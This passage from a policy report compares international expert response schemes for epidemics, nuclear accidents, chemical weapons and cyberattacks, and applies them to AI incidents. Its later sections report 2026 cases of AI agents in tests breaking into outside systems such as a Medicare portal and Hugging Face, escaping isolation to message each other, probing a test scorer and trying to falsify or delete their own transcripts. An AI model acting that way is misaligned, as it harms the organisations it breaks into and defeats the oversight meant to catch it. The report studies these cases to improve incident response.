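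Bulape was hard to reach, but it was much safer than North Kivu, and the virus was the species that has a vaccine. The outbreak suggests that the system built after 2014 works well when an outbreak is small and responders can reach it.

### A fast alarm and a huge epidemic in 2026

The next outbreak had neither advantage. The first known patient, a health worker in Congo's Ituri province, fell ill on 24 April 2026. WHO (2026) reported that it received an alert on 5 May about an unknown illness that had killed four health workers within four days, and that a rapid response team investigated on 13 May. The laboratory in the provincial capital found no Ebola in 20 samples, because its standard test cannot detect the Bundibugyo virus, a rarer cause of the disease. The national institute in Kinshasa identified the virus on 15 May.

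WHO described this as a four-week gap in detection, although its own dates are about three weeks apart. The eight days between the alert and the field investigation stand out more, because in Gulu an officer from WHO's country office had set out the day after the office heard. Ituri was much more dangerous to travel in, which may explain some of the difference.

WHO's director-general declared an international emergency on 16 May, one day after the outbreak was confirmed and before his expert committee had met. By 18 May, 20 experts from the health ministry and 18 from WHO had gone from Kinshasa to Bunia, the provincial capital.

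It was not enough to prevent a large outbreak. By 17 November Congo had 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). Only the West African epidemic was larger. This makes it harder to blame the 2014 disaster mainly on the late declaration. The 2026 outbreak was already larger when it was confirmed, though, with 246 suspected cases that day, about twice as many as in Guinea in March 2014.

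The shortages were different from those in West Africa. In late August, patients occupied about 65% of Congo's 1,308 treatment beds. The number of laboratories had grown from two to 22, and they could test several times as many samples as they received. But some treatment centres in Ituri were full, and Haut-Uélé, a neighbouring province with six affected health zones, had no standard Ebola treatment centre. More than half of that week's deaths occurred outside the treatment centres. WHO acknowledged that adding capacity was not reliably bringing the disease under control.

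Responders often could not reach the sick or win their trust. In the first week, they followed up only 21% of known contacts, which WHO (2026) attributed to insecurity and limits on movement. By August they were following up 82% to 86%, still below the 95% target. Some families refused safe burials. In November WHO called rising insecurity the greatest obstacle to expanding the response. There was no licensed vaccine against this virus, so the response depended on finding and isolating people.

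The August report lists GOARN among the partners sending experts but does not give a number. A few dozen more epidemiologists would not have opened the roads, but without that number it is impossible to judge GOARN's effect on the epidemic.

Foreign help was also weaker than it might have been. InterAction (2026), an alliance of American aid charities, argued that reduced US technical leadership had left less surge capacity and poorer coordination. Its members depend partly on US aid, so they had reason to stress the cuts. The United States still promised in May to pay for up to 50 treatment units, and KFF reported that more CDC experts were preparing to travel from Atlanta.

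WHO and the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention, the African Union's health agency, set up a joint support team in Kampala. The team became fully operational on 29 June, according to China Daily's *China CDC experts join intl Ebola fight* (2026). That was 45 days after the outbreak was declared. China sent two experts to the team.

### How far national teams have replaced foreign ones

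Uganda no longer needs outside help in the first days of an Ebola outbreak. Congo can identify the virus and lead the response itself, but still needs outside help when an outbreak grows.

| Outbreak | Laboratory that identified the virus | Early responders |
|---|---|---|
| Gulu, 2000 | South Africa | A WHO officer and a ministry expert, then teams from abroad |
| Guinea, 2014 | France | Médecins Sans Frontières and a WHO team |
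| Uganda, 2025 | Three national laboratories | A national medical team of 44 |
| Ituri, Congo, 2026 | The national institute in Kinshasa | 20 ministry experts and 18 from WHO |
| Uganda, 2026 | A national laboratory | The national medical team |

When the Bundibugyo virus reached Kampala in May 2026, Uganda's health ministry called the people on its roster. One of them, Allan Mugarura, had just finished a night shift in a maternity ward. He travelled through the night by motorbike and car to the referral hospital, where the team opened a treatment unit within 24 hours of the declaration. Before Uganda had a standing team, opening a unit took two to four weeks because the ministry had to find volunteers and equipment first.

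WHO and a German charity helped run the roster's first training in December 2021 and prepared seven Ugandan trainers, who then taught others. By May 2026, 148 people were available for immediate deployment, and further training raised the pool to about 354. The ministry takes only a few people from any one hospital, so that the hospital can keep working while they are away. GOARN could benefit from doing the same, since a partner can spare one epidemiologist more easily than four.

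Uganda had 20 confirmed cases and two deaths. Its situation was much easier than Congo's, with a few imported infections and no war in the affected area. Most of the patients spoke French, but few of the team did, so the doctors had to use translation apps on their phones. The team also needs more tents and generators, and has no secure funding for further training.

In the summer Uganda sent 55 members of the team to two treatment centres in Congo, the team's first deployment abroad. They went under an agreement between the two governments, not through GOARN. A neighbouring country can send people who have treated the same disease and live a day's drive away, which no European institute can do. But the governments didn't sign the agreement until 23 June, 39 days after both had confirmed the outbreak. If they had agreed on the terms before the outbreak, the doctors could have crossed the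 border in May.

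## International expert teams for cyberattacks, nuclear accidents and chemical weapons

Governments agreed in advance on most of the terms of foreign help in a nuclear accident. Five months after the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986, they adopted a treaty on who directs foreign helpers, who pays them and who is liable for any damage they cause.

Nuclear, chemical and cyber teams resemble AI incident responders more than epidemiologists do. These teams examine equipment or substances that few people understand, and their findings may embarrass a company or implicate a foreign government.

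### The nuclear treaty and its register

Under the *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident*, a state can ask another state for help directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body in Vienna that administers the treaty. A state can ask for help even if the accident happened in another country, since fallout crosses borders. The same rule would suit an AI incident in which the harm and the faulty system are in different countries, although the convention does not give the harmed state a right to inspect a reactor abroad.

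A state that receives a request must promptly say whether it can help and on what terms, but it may refuse. It may help for free or ask to be reimbursed, and in deciding which, it must consider the needs of developing countries and of countries without nuclear facilities. GOARN's partners, by contrast, always pay their experts' salaries themselves.

The requesting state directs the whole operation on its territory. The assisting state, after consulting the requesting state, names a leader to supervise the people and equipment it sends.

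The treaty is most useful on liability. Unless the two sides agree otherwise, the requesting state cannot sue the helpers for damage they cause, and it has to handle claims that other people bring against them. It also compensates helpers who are injured. The protection doesn't cover wilful misconduct, and when a state joins it can opt out of these rules or refuse to apply them to gross negligence. An engineer sent to help with an AI incident would need to know before she travelled whether she could be held liable if, for example, she advised a power company to restart an AI agent and the power failed again.

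The treaty also obliges states to tell the IAEA which experts and equipment they could lend. Since 2000 the agency has run a register for this, now called the Response and Assistance Network (RANET). According to the IAEA's *EPR-RANET 2018* (2018), problems with the first version discouraged countries from joining, and governments did not accept a new design until 2005.

A government registers its teams under set categories, such as finding lost radioactive sources, measuring doses or treating patients, so the IAEA knows roughly what each country has before an accident. GOARN has known less about its partners. Registration does not commit a government to lending its teams. When the United Arab Emirates joined, Gulf Today (2024) reported that any loan would still need to go through the country's own approval process. By then 43 countries had registered.

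The Emirates' entry includes two hospitals and Nawah Energy Company, which operates the country's nuclear power plant. So a company can take part if its government registers it. GOARN's not-for-profit rule would exclude most such companies, even though they may employ the only people who know how a particular reactor works.

### Small nuclear missions and a large accident

When a country requests help, the IAEA's emergency centre first gives advice from Vienna. It can then send a small fact-finding mission to judge whether the country needs more help (IAEA, *International assistance*). The centre has 29 permanent experts and more than 200 staff on standby (IAEA, *From Preparedness to Resilience*).

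Liberia needed only the fact-finding mission. In May 2024, staff at the main hospital in Monrovia detected an unidentified radioactive source in a maintenance room, and the country's environmental agency called the IAEA. Two specialists arrived on 21 May. They identified the material as caesium-137, probably from an old cancer treatment machine, and took it out of a storm drain. By the next day it was in a shielded container that the Liberians had supplied, and the hospital did not have to close at any point.

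The request also came in May, so the specialists took at most 20 days to arrive. Liberia did not join the treaty until a few months later, but the IAEA helps any state that asks. This is the agency's own account of a success, though the result is easy to believe because the task was so well defined.

A mission to Lebanon combined travel with remote work. After the explosion in Beirut's port in August 2020, the government wanted to know whether radioactive material stored there was dangerous. Danish, French and IAEA experts took measurements at the port in September. Lebanese experts collected samples for laboratories in France and Switzerland to analyse, so the laboratory staff did not have to travel to Beirut with their instruments during the pandemic. The IAEA reports that neither the experts at the port nor the laboratories found a hazard.

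The IAEA's RANET manual calls remote help "external based support" and treats it as a normal part of a mission, with its own named leader. A written plan for each mission covers finances, diplomacy and logistics. WHO has also used remote help, but IAEA has gone further in making it something a state can request.

Japan did not ask for assistance under the treaty after the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear accident in March 2011, and nobody used RANET. Japan had a large nuclear industry and could approach its allies directly. RANET also had no category for advice on saving a damaged plant until the IAEA added one in 2013. Small missions to places without specialists are therefore a poor guide to how RANET would perform in a major accident, when the affected state may have many experts of its own and strong reasons to keep foreigners away from the site.

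### A chemical team that can leave in a day

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has 193 member states. It employs its own inspectors, so it does not have to borrow people when an emergency begins.

In 2016 the OPCW set up a team to help states after a chemical attack by a terrorist group or another non-state actor. OPCW's *Establishment of a Rapid Response Assistance Team* (2016) bases the team on Article X of the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which a state can request help and the director-general can take emergency measures if there are victims and the need is urgent. The team has at least five inspectors, including an analytical chemist and an explosives specialist. If conditions allow, it leaves within 24 hours of receiving the relevant information from the state. The OPCW already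 pays the inspectors' salaries, and voluntary funds cover extra costs such as flights.

To ask for the team, a government contacts OPCW's operations centre and follows up with a formal request within six hours. The request form lists nine kinds of help to tick, from identifying the chemical to advising doctors, so that an official under stress does not have to work out what to ask for. OPCW's *Guidelines for States Parties Requesting a Rapid Response and Assistance Mission* (2016) attaches an agreement on the team's legal immunities for states that have not already signed one. OPCW advises governments to read it in advance, because such agreements often need clearance from several parts of a government.

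There is little sign that anyone has used the team. OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) lists improvised operations in Syria, Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom but does not mention the team.

The 24-hour target also depends on information that many states have not provided. As of May 2025, 20 members had given OPCW no usable information on visas for its inspectors, and 51 had not said where inspectors should enter the country. For 107, OPCW had no record of which radio frequencies a team could use. The convention legally obliges members to provide these details, and governments have had since 1997 to do so. Compliance would probably be worse under a new AI scheme that relied on voluntary promises.

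OPCW also has trouble keeping experienced inspectors. They can normally serve for only seven years, which OPCW says makes it hard to maintain the right mix of skills. In November 2024 its member states allowed it to rehire former inspectors.

The convention contains much stronger tools. A member can demand a "challenge inspection" of another member it suspects of cheating, or ask for a formal investigation of an alleged attack. No state has requested either since the convention took effect in 1997. Governments have repeatedly preferred narrower visits that the host invites, perhaps because a formal accusation is hard to withdraw if inspectors find nothing. Building an AI scheme around a power to inspect unwilling states would therefore be unwise.

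### Poisonings in Salisbury and Siberia

The narrower visits are called technical assistance visits. Their legal basis is a single subparagraph of Article VIII that covers technical help to member states.

On 4 March 2018, a nerve agent poisoned three people in Salisbury, in southern England. British scientists had already identified the chemical when the government asked the OPCW to send a team. An advance party arrived on 19 March, and the full team worked from 21 to 23 March. Britain needed the team's independence more than its chemical expertise, because other governments might not accept a British laboratory's findings in a case that Britain blamed on Russia.

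The team therefore repeated the important steps itself. It checked the three patients' identities against official documents, took their blood and collected samples from places that might still be contaminated. It kept a record of everyone who handled each sample. It took portions of the samples the British had collected so that other laboratories could check the British analysis. The OPCW's *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2018), published on 12 April, confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical and noted that it was very pure. The public summary did not name the chemical or say who had used it, and only member states could read the full report.

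OPCW moved faster when two more people fell ill in nearby Amesbury that summer. Britain asked for help on 13 July, and the team had collected its samples and left by 18 July, according to OPCW (2018). The inspectors' experience with the same government four months earlier presumably helped.

The Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny fell ill in Siberia on 20 August 2020 and was soon in a hospital in Berlin. Germany asked OPCW for help on 4 September, according to OPCW's *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2020). An OPCW team took blood and urine samples from Navalny with his consent. OPCW's laboratories found traces of a nerve agent similar to some that the convention bans.

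The suspected crime took place in Russia, but the OPCW did not need Russia's permission because the patient was in Germany. In an AI incident, a team could likewise do much of its investigation with the consent of the state and the company that hold the evidence, even if another government objects.

In October 2020 Russia asked OPCW to send experts there as well. According to OPCW's *Case of Mr Alexei Navalny*, OPCW was willing to send them on the same conditions as in Germany, including Navalny's consent to the use of his Russian medical records and samples. The visit did not take place. Russia blamed OPCW and said it had wanted joint analysis of the samples taken at the hospital in Omsk (Russian Federation, 2021). It also said that OPCW had refused to disclose the chemical's formula and had told Russia to ask Germany (Russian Federation, 2022).

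Russia had an obvious interest in presenting itself as the cooperative party. Still, the refusal over the formula fits OPCW's practice of letting the requesting state decide whether to release the results of a visit. That practice encourages states to ask for help, but it could be dangerous in an AI incident, where a government might withhold a finding that users of the same model in other countries urgently need.

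### Ukraine's samples

Ukraine has used the visits to document chemical attacks during the war with Russia. OPCW's first two reports, in November 2024 and February 2025, confirmed that CS, a riot control agent the convention forbids as a method of warfare, was present on the front line in the Dnipropetrovsk region. On the day Ukraine received the second report, it asked OPCW to declassify and publish it (OPCW, 2025).

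A third report followed in June. OPCW's *Report of the Technical Assistance Visit on the Activities Carried Out* (2025) describes the request for that visit, which concerned samples already in Ukraine's custody, along with documents and other evidence. Laboratory analysis can establish what such samples contain, but other evidence is needed to establish where they came from. In Salisbury, the team could collect its own samples. An AI team working from logs that a developer has chosen to hand over will be in a situation more like the one in Ukraine.

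Identifying a chemical also does not show who used it. By the time of the UK government's *Statement to the 110th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*, Ukraine had reported more than 10,000 violations and was asking OPCW to help identify those responsible, a request Britain supported. Naming those responsible would make the visits more valuable to a victim, but would probably also make some states less willing to let inspectors in.

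Donors pay for part of this work. Britain has given over one million euros since 2022 to an OPCW fund for assistance to Ukraine, according to the UK government's *Statement to the 109th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*. Donor funding works for a country with wealthy allies that care about the result.

### Cyber teams and paid retainers

Cyberattacks have no equivalent of the nuclear treaty or OPCW. States get help from a patchwork of allies, companies and regional schemes.

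Lithuania leads the EU's Cyber Rapid Response Teams, a defence project. Several EU governments contribute specialists from their own agencies and armed forces and keep paying their salaries, so the model is close to GOARN's, with governments in place of universities. Ukraine asked for a team in February 2022, and the participating countries activated one two days before Russia's full-scale invasion. The invasion then made work inside Ukraine far more dangerous.

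The EU Cybersecurity Reserve, created under the EU's Cyber Solidarity Act, relies on private security firms. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, selects them through public tenders and contracts them in advance to help with serious incidents. The European Commission is contributing €36 million, according to its *ENISA to operate the EU Cybersecurity Reserve* (2025). That is probably more than the value of the expert time GOARN's partners donate in a decade, although private incident responders cost more than public health staff.

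EU member states, EU institutions and some non-EU countries that belong to the EU's digital funding programme can ask for help. According to Design & Reuse, requests go through a national incident response team or crisis authority, and ENISA assesses them. A hospital or port under attack therefore needs its government's backing before it can get help.

A retainer solves the biggest weakness of a lending network, because a firm paid to be available cannot turn down a request on the grounds that its staff are busy. But a retainer does not create more specialists. In a large attack, the firm's other customers will want the same people, so the contract has to settle which customer gets help first.

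Under the rules in ENISA's *EU Cybersecurity Reserve*, a country can convert services it has not needed for an incident into preparedness work. For instance, a firm paid to be available might test a hospital's defences, and would then know the hospital's systems better if an attack came later. This addresses the usual objection to paying for availability, which is that the money is wasted in quiet years. The same arrangement would suit AI equally well.

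Buyers also have to decide which private firms to trust. ENISA is developing a certification scheme for security providers, starting with incident response, according to eeNews Europe's *ENISA to manage €36m EU Cybersecurity Reserve*.

The reserve has little public record so far. The EU tested it for the first time on 10 and 11 June 2026, in an exercise that simulated attacks on ports and railways (Agence Europe's *EU tests Cybersecurity Reserve in joint exercise simulating cyberattacks on rail networks*). Days later, the European Commission's *EU provides cyber support to Ukraine against major attacks* (2026) announced that Ukraine could now call on it. Ukraine faces more serious attacks than almost any EU member, so the reserve's firms may soon have to handle harder incidents than those in the exercise.

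FIRST, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, connects response teams but does not deploy them. It has linked teams in governments, companies and universities since 1990 and now has hundreds of members around the world. Through FIRST, a bank's security team in Brazil can find the right person at a software company in Japan, and existing members have vouched for both. Members mark sensitive messages with colours that show how far the recipient may pass them on. The teams pay membership fees and their own salaries, so FIRST is cheap to run but has no power to make anyone help.

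### Who came in 2022

Costa Rica, Albania and Montenegro all suffered serious cyberattacks in 2022, and each turned mainly to friendly governments.

In April 2022, a criminal group encrypted computers at Costa Rica's finance ministry and demanded a ransom. The attack disrupted tax collection and customs, and on 8 May the new president declared a national emergency. The United States, Spain, Israel and Microsoft all helped. The largest American contribution, $25 million to strengthen the country's cyber defences, came in March 2023, too late to help with the emergency.

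Hackers working for the Iranian state attacked Albania's government on 15 July and knocked out online public services. The government brought in Microsoft's incident response team, and the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) investigated too. The hackers had been inside the network for about 14 months, so the investigators had a long history to reconstruct. The US military's Cyber Command later sent a team to look for further intrusions.

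Microsoft, which was helping to investigate, knew the software better than any visiting expert could. But the hackers had first got in through one of its own products, SharePoint, which gave the company a conflict of interest. The conflict was mild in this case because the server lacked a security update that had been available for years. It would be much more serious if an AI developer investigated a previously unknown fault in its own model.

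Montenegro's government systems came under attack in late August. By the end of the month, the government had announced that an FBI team was coming, and France's cybersecurity agency also sent specialists. Albania and Montenegro belong to NATO, and Costa Rica is a close partner of the United States. A country without such ties could not have counted on the same response, which is a good argument for a scheme that any state can use.

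None of the three governments has said much publicly about what the foreign teams could see. The main exception is Cyber Command's mission to Albania, where the team searched networks the Albanians had chosen.

### The schemes side by side

Every scheme that sends people requires the host's consent. The schemes differ much more in how they use private companies and in who controls the findings.

| Scheme | Consent | Arranged in advance | Private companies | Remote or on site | Secrecy | Speed |
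|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOARN | State asks or accepts WHO's offer | Institutions join, then offer people case by case | Not-for-profit members only | Mostly on site | WHO clears reports and papers | Within 48 hours of a request during SARS; over a week after the alert in 2018 |
| RANET | State asks | States register teams and equipment | Yes, through their government | Both | Treaty limits use of confidential information | At most 20 days in Liberia |
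| OPCW rapid team | State asks | Permanent inspectors; standard request form | No | On site, with outside laboratories | Team's papers are immune from search | Target of 24 hours |
| OPCW technical visit | State asks | Permanent inspectors; approved laboratories | No | On site, with outside laboratories | Full report classified at first | Five days from request to departure in Amesbury |
| EU Cyber Rapid Response Teams | State asks | Governments name specialists | No | Both | Little published | Little published |
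| EU Cybersecurity Reserve | State or EU body asks | Firms under contract | Yes, they do the work | Depends on the incident | Depends on the contract | First tested in June 2026 |
| FIRST | Each member decides what to share | Teams join with sponsors | Yes, as members | Remote | Colour labels limit sharing | No missions |

The times are not strictly comparable because they are measured from different events. The fastest schemes use people whose employers have already agreed to release them, either because emergencies are their job or because somebody has paid for their time. A register like RANET's helps a coordinator find the right team, but the lending government must still decide whether to send it.

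### Letting foreigners into a network

An investigator on a computer network may ask for an administrator's password, a map of the network and months of logs, much of which an intruder would also want. Someone could misuse this access to shut down a power station, a risk that doesn't arise when an epidemiologist asks for a list of patients, although that list is sensitive too.

The state also cannot be sure what the expert takes away with her. A password copied during a cyber mission may still work next month, whereas a radiation specialist who takes home a soil sample gains no power over the place it came from. The risk is greatest with a foreign government's team, because that government usually has spies who would like the same access. Cyber Command openly says that what it learns on such missions helps protect American networks. A host may consider this a fair exchange for free help,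 but it should know that it is giving information in return.

The nuclear treaty addresses this fear by requiring both sides to protect confidential information and use it only for the assistance they agreed on. Helpers must also make every effort to coordinate with the host before releasing information to the public, but the host has no veto. If a helper breaks these rules, the host has few remedies, because the treaty also gives helpers immunity from arrest and prosecution for what they do in the course of their duties.

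OPCW's immunities go further. The host may inspect the rapid team's equipment at the border to confirm it matches what the team declared, but it cannot search the team's papers or seize its property. Inspectors need this protection so that a government cannot confiscate evidence it dislikes. If a cyber or AI team had the same immunity, the host could not check whether a laptop the team was taking home contained a copy of the electricity company's records.

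A private firm on contract would not normally have diplomatic immunity, so a client can sue it, and a leak could ruin its business. But it may also work for the company whose product failed, and its own government may be able to demand the information it holds.

A more practical safeguard is to limit what the visitors can reach, as Albania did through its choice of networks. A host can also keep all the data on its own computers, give each visitor a temporary account that records every action, and close the accounts when the mission ends. The visitors could then keep full immunity for their notes and opinions without taking any of the host's data home. This also works for remote experts if the host sets up the accounts in advance.

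## What outside experts could do in an AI incident

After the power cut in the first section's example, the electricity company, the government and the developer would have about eight jobs to do between them. Outside experts could do some of these well from another continent, but they could only advise on the jobs that must be done by whoever controls the machines or the model.

### Eight tasks

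Someone first has to save the logs, which record what the agent read, wrote and did, before an engineer restarts the system or a computer deletes old entries to make room. *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the industry project Coalition for Secure AI, recommends recording the time, the account, the full instructions and answers, the model version and every tool the agent used. It also advises copying everything before anyone blocks or resets the agent, because blocking or resetting it can destroy evidence. An expert on the phone can tell staff what to copy, but nobody can recover records the company never kept. Missing records may be common, as James Perry, who leads incident response at the security firm CrowdStrike, calls AI systems "often unlogged" in *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists*, the programme of a 2026 workshop at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology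 (NIST).

Investigators then need to know which model and version acted. Developers update their models often, and the electricity company will have added its own settings, such as standing instructions for the agent. The fault may appear only with one combination of version and settings. If the agent attacked from outside, the victim may not know whose model it was, or even that a model was involved.

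Experts could next try to reproduce the behaviour in a safe copy of the system. A model can respond differently to the same request each time, so a single run without trouble proves very little. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, thinks investigators need complete transcripts, interviews with staff, searches of the training data and the ability to run every model involved. METR would also like experiments that remove part of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. Only the developer could realistically do that, because it means retraining a model.

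Halting the agent halfway through a repair could leave the grid in a worse state than letting it finish. At the NIST workshop, Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services said the other options were to go back to an earlier version of the model or to cut off a source of information that other systems may depend on. Brennen (2026) warns in *AI Incident Response Guidebook* that finding the cause can take weeks. She recommends that every AI system have a plan, written before it goes into use, for what to do with it in the meantime. A visiting AI specialist can explain the risks of each option, but the company's grid engineers should choose.

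Other companies may be using the same model, so the developer and its customers have to search their own logs for similar behaviour. These logs will be too large for investigators to read without AI. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that attackers can also target these AI tools. A team would be wise to use a model from a different developer.

The victim closes the weakness, changes its passwords and checks that the agent left nothing behind, while the developer changes the model or restricts what it can do. Outside experts are most useful after these repairs, when someone needs to try hard to make the old fault reappear.

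The remaining jobs are to warn others and report the incident. A good warning lets other companies protect themselves without teaching criminals how the attack worked. The duty to report to regulators usually stays with the company, and deadlines differ between jurisdictions. But visiting experts can write an independent technical account, which other governments may trust more than the company's own.

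| Task | Main skill | Access needed | Possible remotely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the logs | Computer forensics | The victim's systems and the developer's records | Advice only; local staff make the copies |
| Identify the model and version | Reading AI logs | The company's settings and the developer's version records | Yes |
| Reproduce the behaviour | Testing AI models | The same version, full transcripts and computing power | Yes, if the developer agrees |
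| Stop or restrict the system | Running the affected service | Control of the agent or its account | Advice only |
| Find other affected systems | Searching very large logs | The developer's logs and those of other users | Yes |
| Repair | Security engineering; model training | Administrator rights; model weights | Partly |
| Warn others | Technical writing | The findings and a list of contacts | Yes |
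| Report | Law and technical writing | The findings and permission to publish them | Yes |

Outside experts could do almost all of this work remotely, unlike outbreak work such as taking blood samples. They would travel mainly when the company or the developer does not want its records to leave the building.

### The evidence is somewhere else

The decisive evidence about a hosted model, which runs on computers its developer owns or rents, is held by a company that is often abroad. Unlike a doctor, who can take another blood sample from the patient if the first one spoils, outside experts depend on that company for the evidence. Australia faced this problem in 2026.

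On 19 June, Australian time, an AI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, was running the agent in an internal test and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent retrieved non-public data, but neither OpenAI nor the Australian government has found evidence that it reached patient records.

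The government later released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on these messages, reports that OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, during a review of old test runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September, 12 weeks after the breach. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, and staff first looked at it the following afternoon. They began checking the claim after the weekend and confirmed the weakness on 15 September.

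Services Australia told the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles national cybersecurity, the same day. But it did not ask OpenAI for details until 22 September, even though the email had offered a briefing and supporting evidence (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email*, 2026, citing the Guardian).

A visiting team could not have helped in the first 12 weeks, because nobody in Australia knew there was anything to investigate. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email. OpenAI waited about a month to send that email because it wanted more facts first. Kwon told the inquiry that the company now thinks it is better to warn people with partial information.

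From 11 September, an outside expert could have helped, even by phone, by telling the agency to save the portal's June logs immediately and to ask OpenAI that day for the agent's full transcript. The agency didn't ask for it until 11 days later. With both records, the expert could have independently checked OpenAI's statement about patient data.

It would have been harder to find out why a request for spending figures ended in a break-in. OpenAI's internal agent lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, so testing the public version would not have settled the question. Investigators would have needed OpenAI to let them run the internal agent.

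Australia also has its own AI Safety Institute, which heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI's email. A roster of foreign experts does little to help a government that is slow to tell its own experts about an incident.

### A search no visitor could take over

On 29 September, OpenAI discovered that its agents had also entered a New South Wales government website in June and reached unpublished historical data on bushfires. It told the state after a 48-hour review, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026). OpenAI gave this warning much faster than the previous one, but it still took three months to discover what its agents had done.

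Outside experts could check a sample of OpenAI's search results or suggest what else to look for, but they could not do the search themselves. OpenAI was searching about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of records with around 7,000 dedicated chips. Five days of that search cost more than the expert time GOARN's partners donate in a year. By early October, the company had warned over 100 organisations around the world.

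Victims also have costs. In *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*, Stone (2026) reports that nobody in the government could tell him what the Medicare response had cost in staff time and outside help.

Other developers have had similar incidents. Anthropic disclosed four cases between July and September in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Meta and Google also disclosed that their models had entered outside companies' systems during tests. In all these cases, the developer presumably held the transcripts, and any victim that hadn't noticed the intrusion depended on the developer to report it.

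Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had looked for unauthorised access to Australian government systems and found none. That may well be true, but nobody in Australia can check it without Anthropic's logs.

### What the victim can find out for itself

Stone argues that AI companies hold almost all the evidence an affected organisation needs. The claim fits the Medicare breach fairly well but is too strong as a general rule, because that organisation's own systems also hold evidence and need repair no matter who attacked them.

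Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download, detected the attack itself when AI agents targeted it in July 2026. It contained the attack and announced on 16 July that the attacker was an autonomous AI agent, but it did not know whose agent it was. Five days later, OpenAI said its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

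By then Hugging Face had done much of the work. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes replacing the affected passwords and access keys, tightening controls, hiring outside forensic specialists and informing the police. According to the account skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the company eventually recovered records of about 17,600 of the attacker's actions, partly from logs the agent had left in an isolated environment for running code.

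OpenAI had its agents' transcripts but did not realise that the agents had attacked Hugging Face. It found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

A trusted go-between might have connected what the two companies knew sooner. Few companies run agents on this scale, so a coordinator who read the 16 July announcement could have asked each of them whether it recognised the activity. That would have saved a few days at most, but the police were looking for a criminal during that time. The two companies cooperated afterwards, and Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's 23-page account of the attack.

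Hugging Face is a technology company with its own security staff. A small ministry would have much more trouble reconstructing thousands of actions by an AI agent from its servers, and it may not be able to afford a forensic firm. Visiting experts, most of whom would be ordinary computer security specialists, could help such a ministry a great deal even without the developer's involvement. They could at least establish what the agent accessed or changed and whether it could get back in.

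### Six days inside OpenAI

Nobody could tell from the victim's records why the agents had attacked. To help find out, OpenAI let three outside investigators into its offices, two from METR and one from another research group, Redwood Research. This is probably the closest anyone has come to an AI assistance mission. However, Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked for the review, whereas a GOARN mission would have started with a request from the affected side.

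METR published the findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had meant to keep its agents isolated from one another during a test of hacking skills, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. Roughly 700 of those later took part in the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's automated scorer worked, and less to steal the answers.

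The agents had also looked for ways to falsify or delete their own transcripts, and had some success with early versions. An investigator should therefore compare the developer's transcripts with a record the agents could not reach. The victim's logs are an obvious candidate.

OpenAI first planned for the investigators to stay two days. They had questions about how OpenAI had put together the data it gave them, so it invited them back for two more days in early August. In their second report, they noted that the data was still incomplete, and OpenAI then provided a fuller set of transcripts on a third visit. The investigators got more than the 2021 mission to China did, but they also depended on their host's goodwill, since OpenAI had no obligation to invite them back.

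OpenAI also chose what they could examine, limiting the review to the period from 26 June to 13 July and excluding earlier incidents during training, its own investigation and its planned fixes. It seems to have been fairly open within those limits, since METR reports that OpenAI redacted no information important to the conclusions, apart from any redactions the report mentions.

Three people for six days is at most 18 person-days on site, about half of one average GOARN deployment. The investigators took no payment from OpenAI, but they used around $400,000 of free computing credits, equivalent to more than two years' pay for a P4 official at WHO. A roster that borrows experts for free would still need a source of computing power, and accepting it from the company under investigation is awkward.

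### Evidence in public view

Outside experts can do some investigation without anyone's permission. For *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) searched the public records of a service that scans websites. They found tens of thousands of requests that apparently came from AI agents, going back at least to March 2026, months before the period that METR reviewed. The requests included attempts to break into three organisations' websites, one of them an Australian government health site. The researchers linked two of the three to activity that OpenAI had already acknowledged.

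They published on 23 September, the day Australia's prime minister announced the breaches. The Australian records dated from June, so if somebody had been watching them then, the health agency might have had a warning weeks before OpenAI noticed anything. A week later, the same group's *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) also reported failed attempts on an American and a Canadian government site, found partly in a Portuguese web archive.

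The researchers saw no sign that any of the attempts had succeeded, but they could not rule out success because they saw only the public part of the traffic. Public records may also not show who is responsible. Transluce, the research group behind much of this work, lists a case from October in its *Incident Investigations* with the note "Model and operator unknown."

Still, a few people can do such work remotely at very little cost, and a government can ask for it without admitting that an incident has occurred. This work would be a sensible first service for an AI roster to offer.

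### Theft, crime and models nobody can recall

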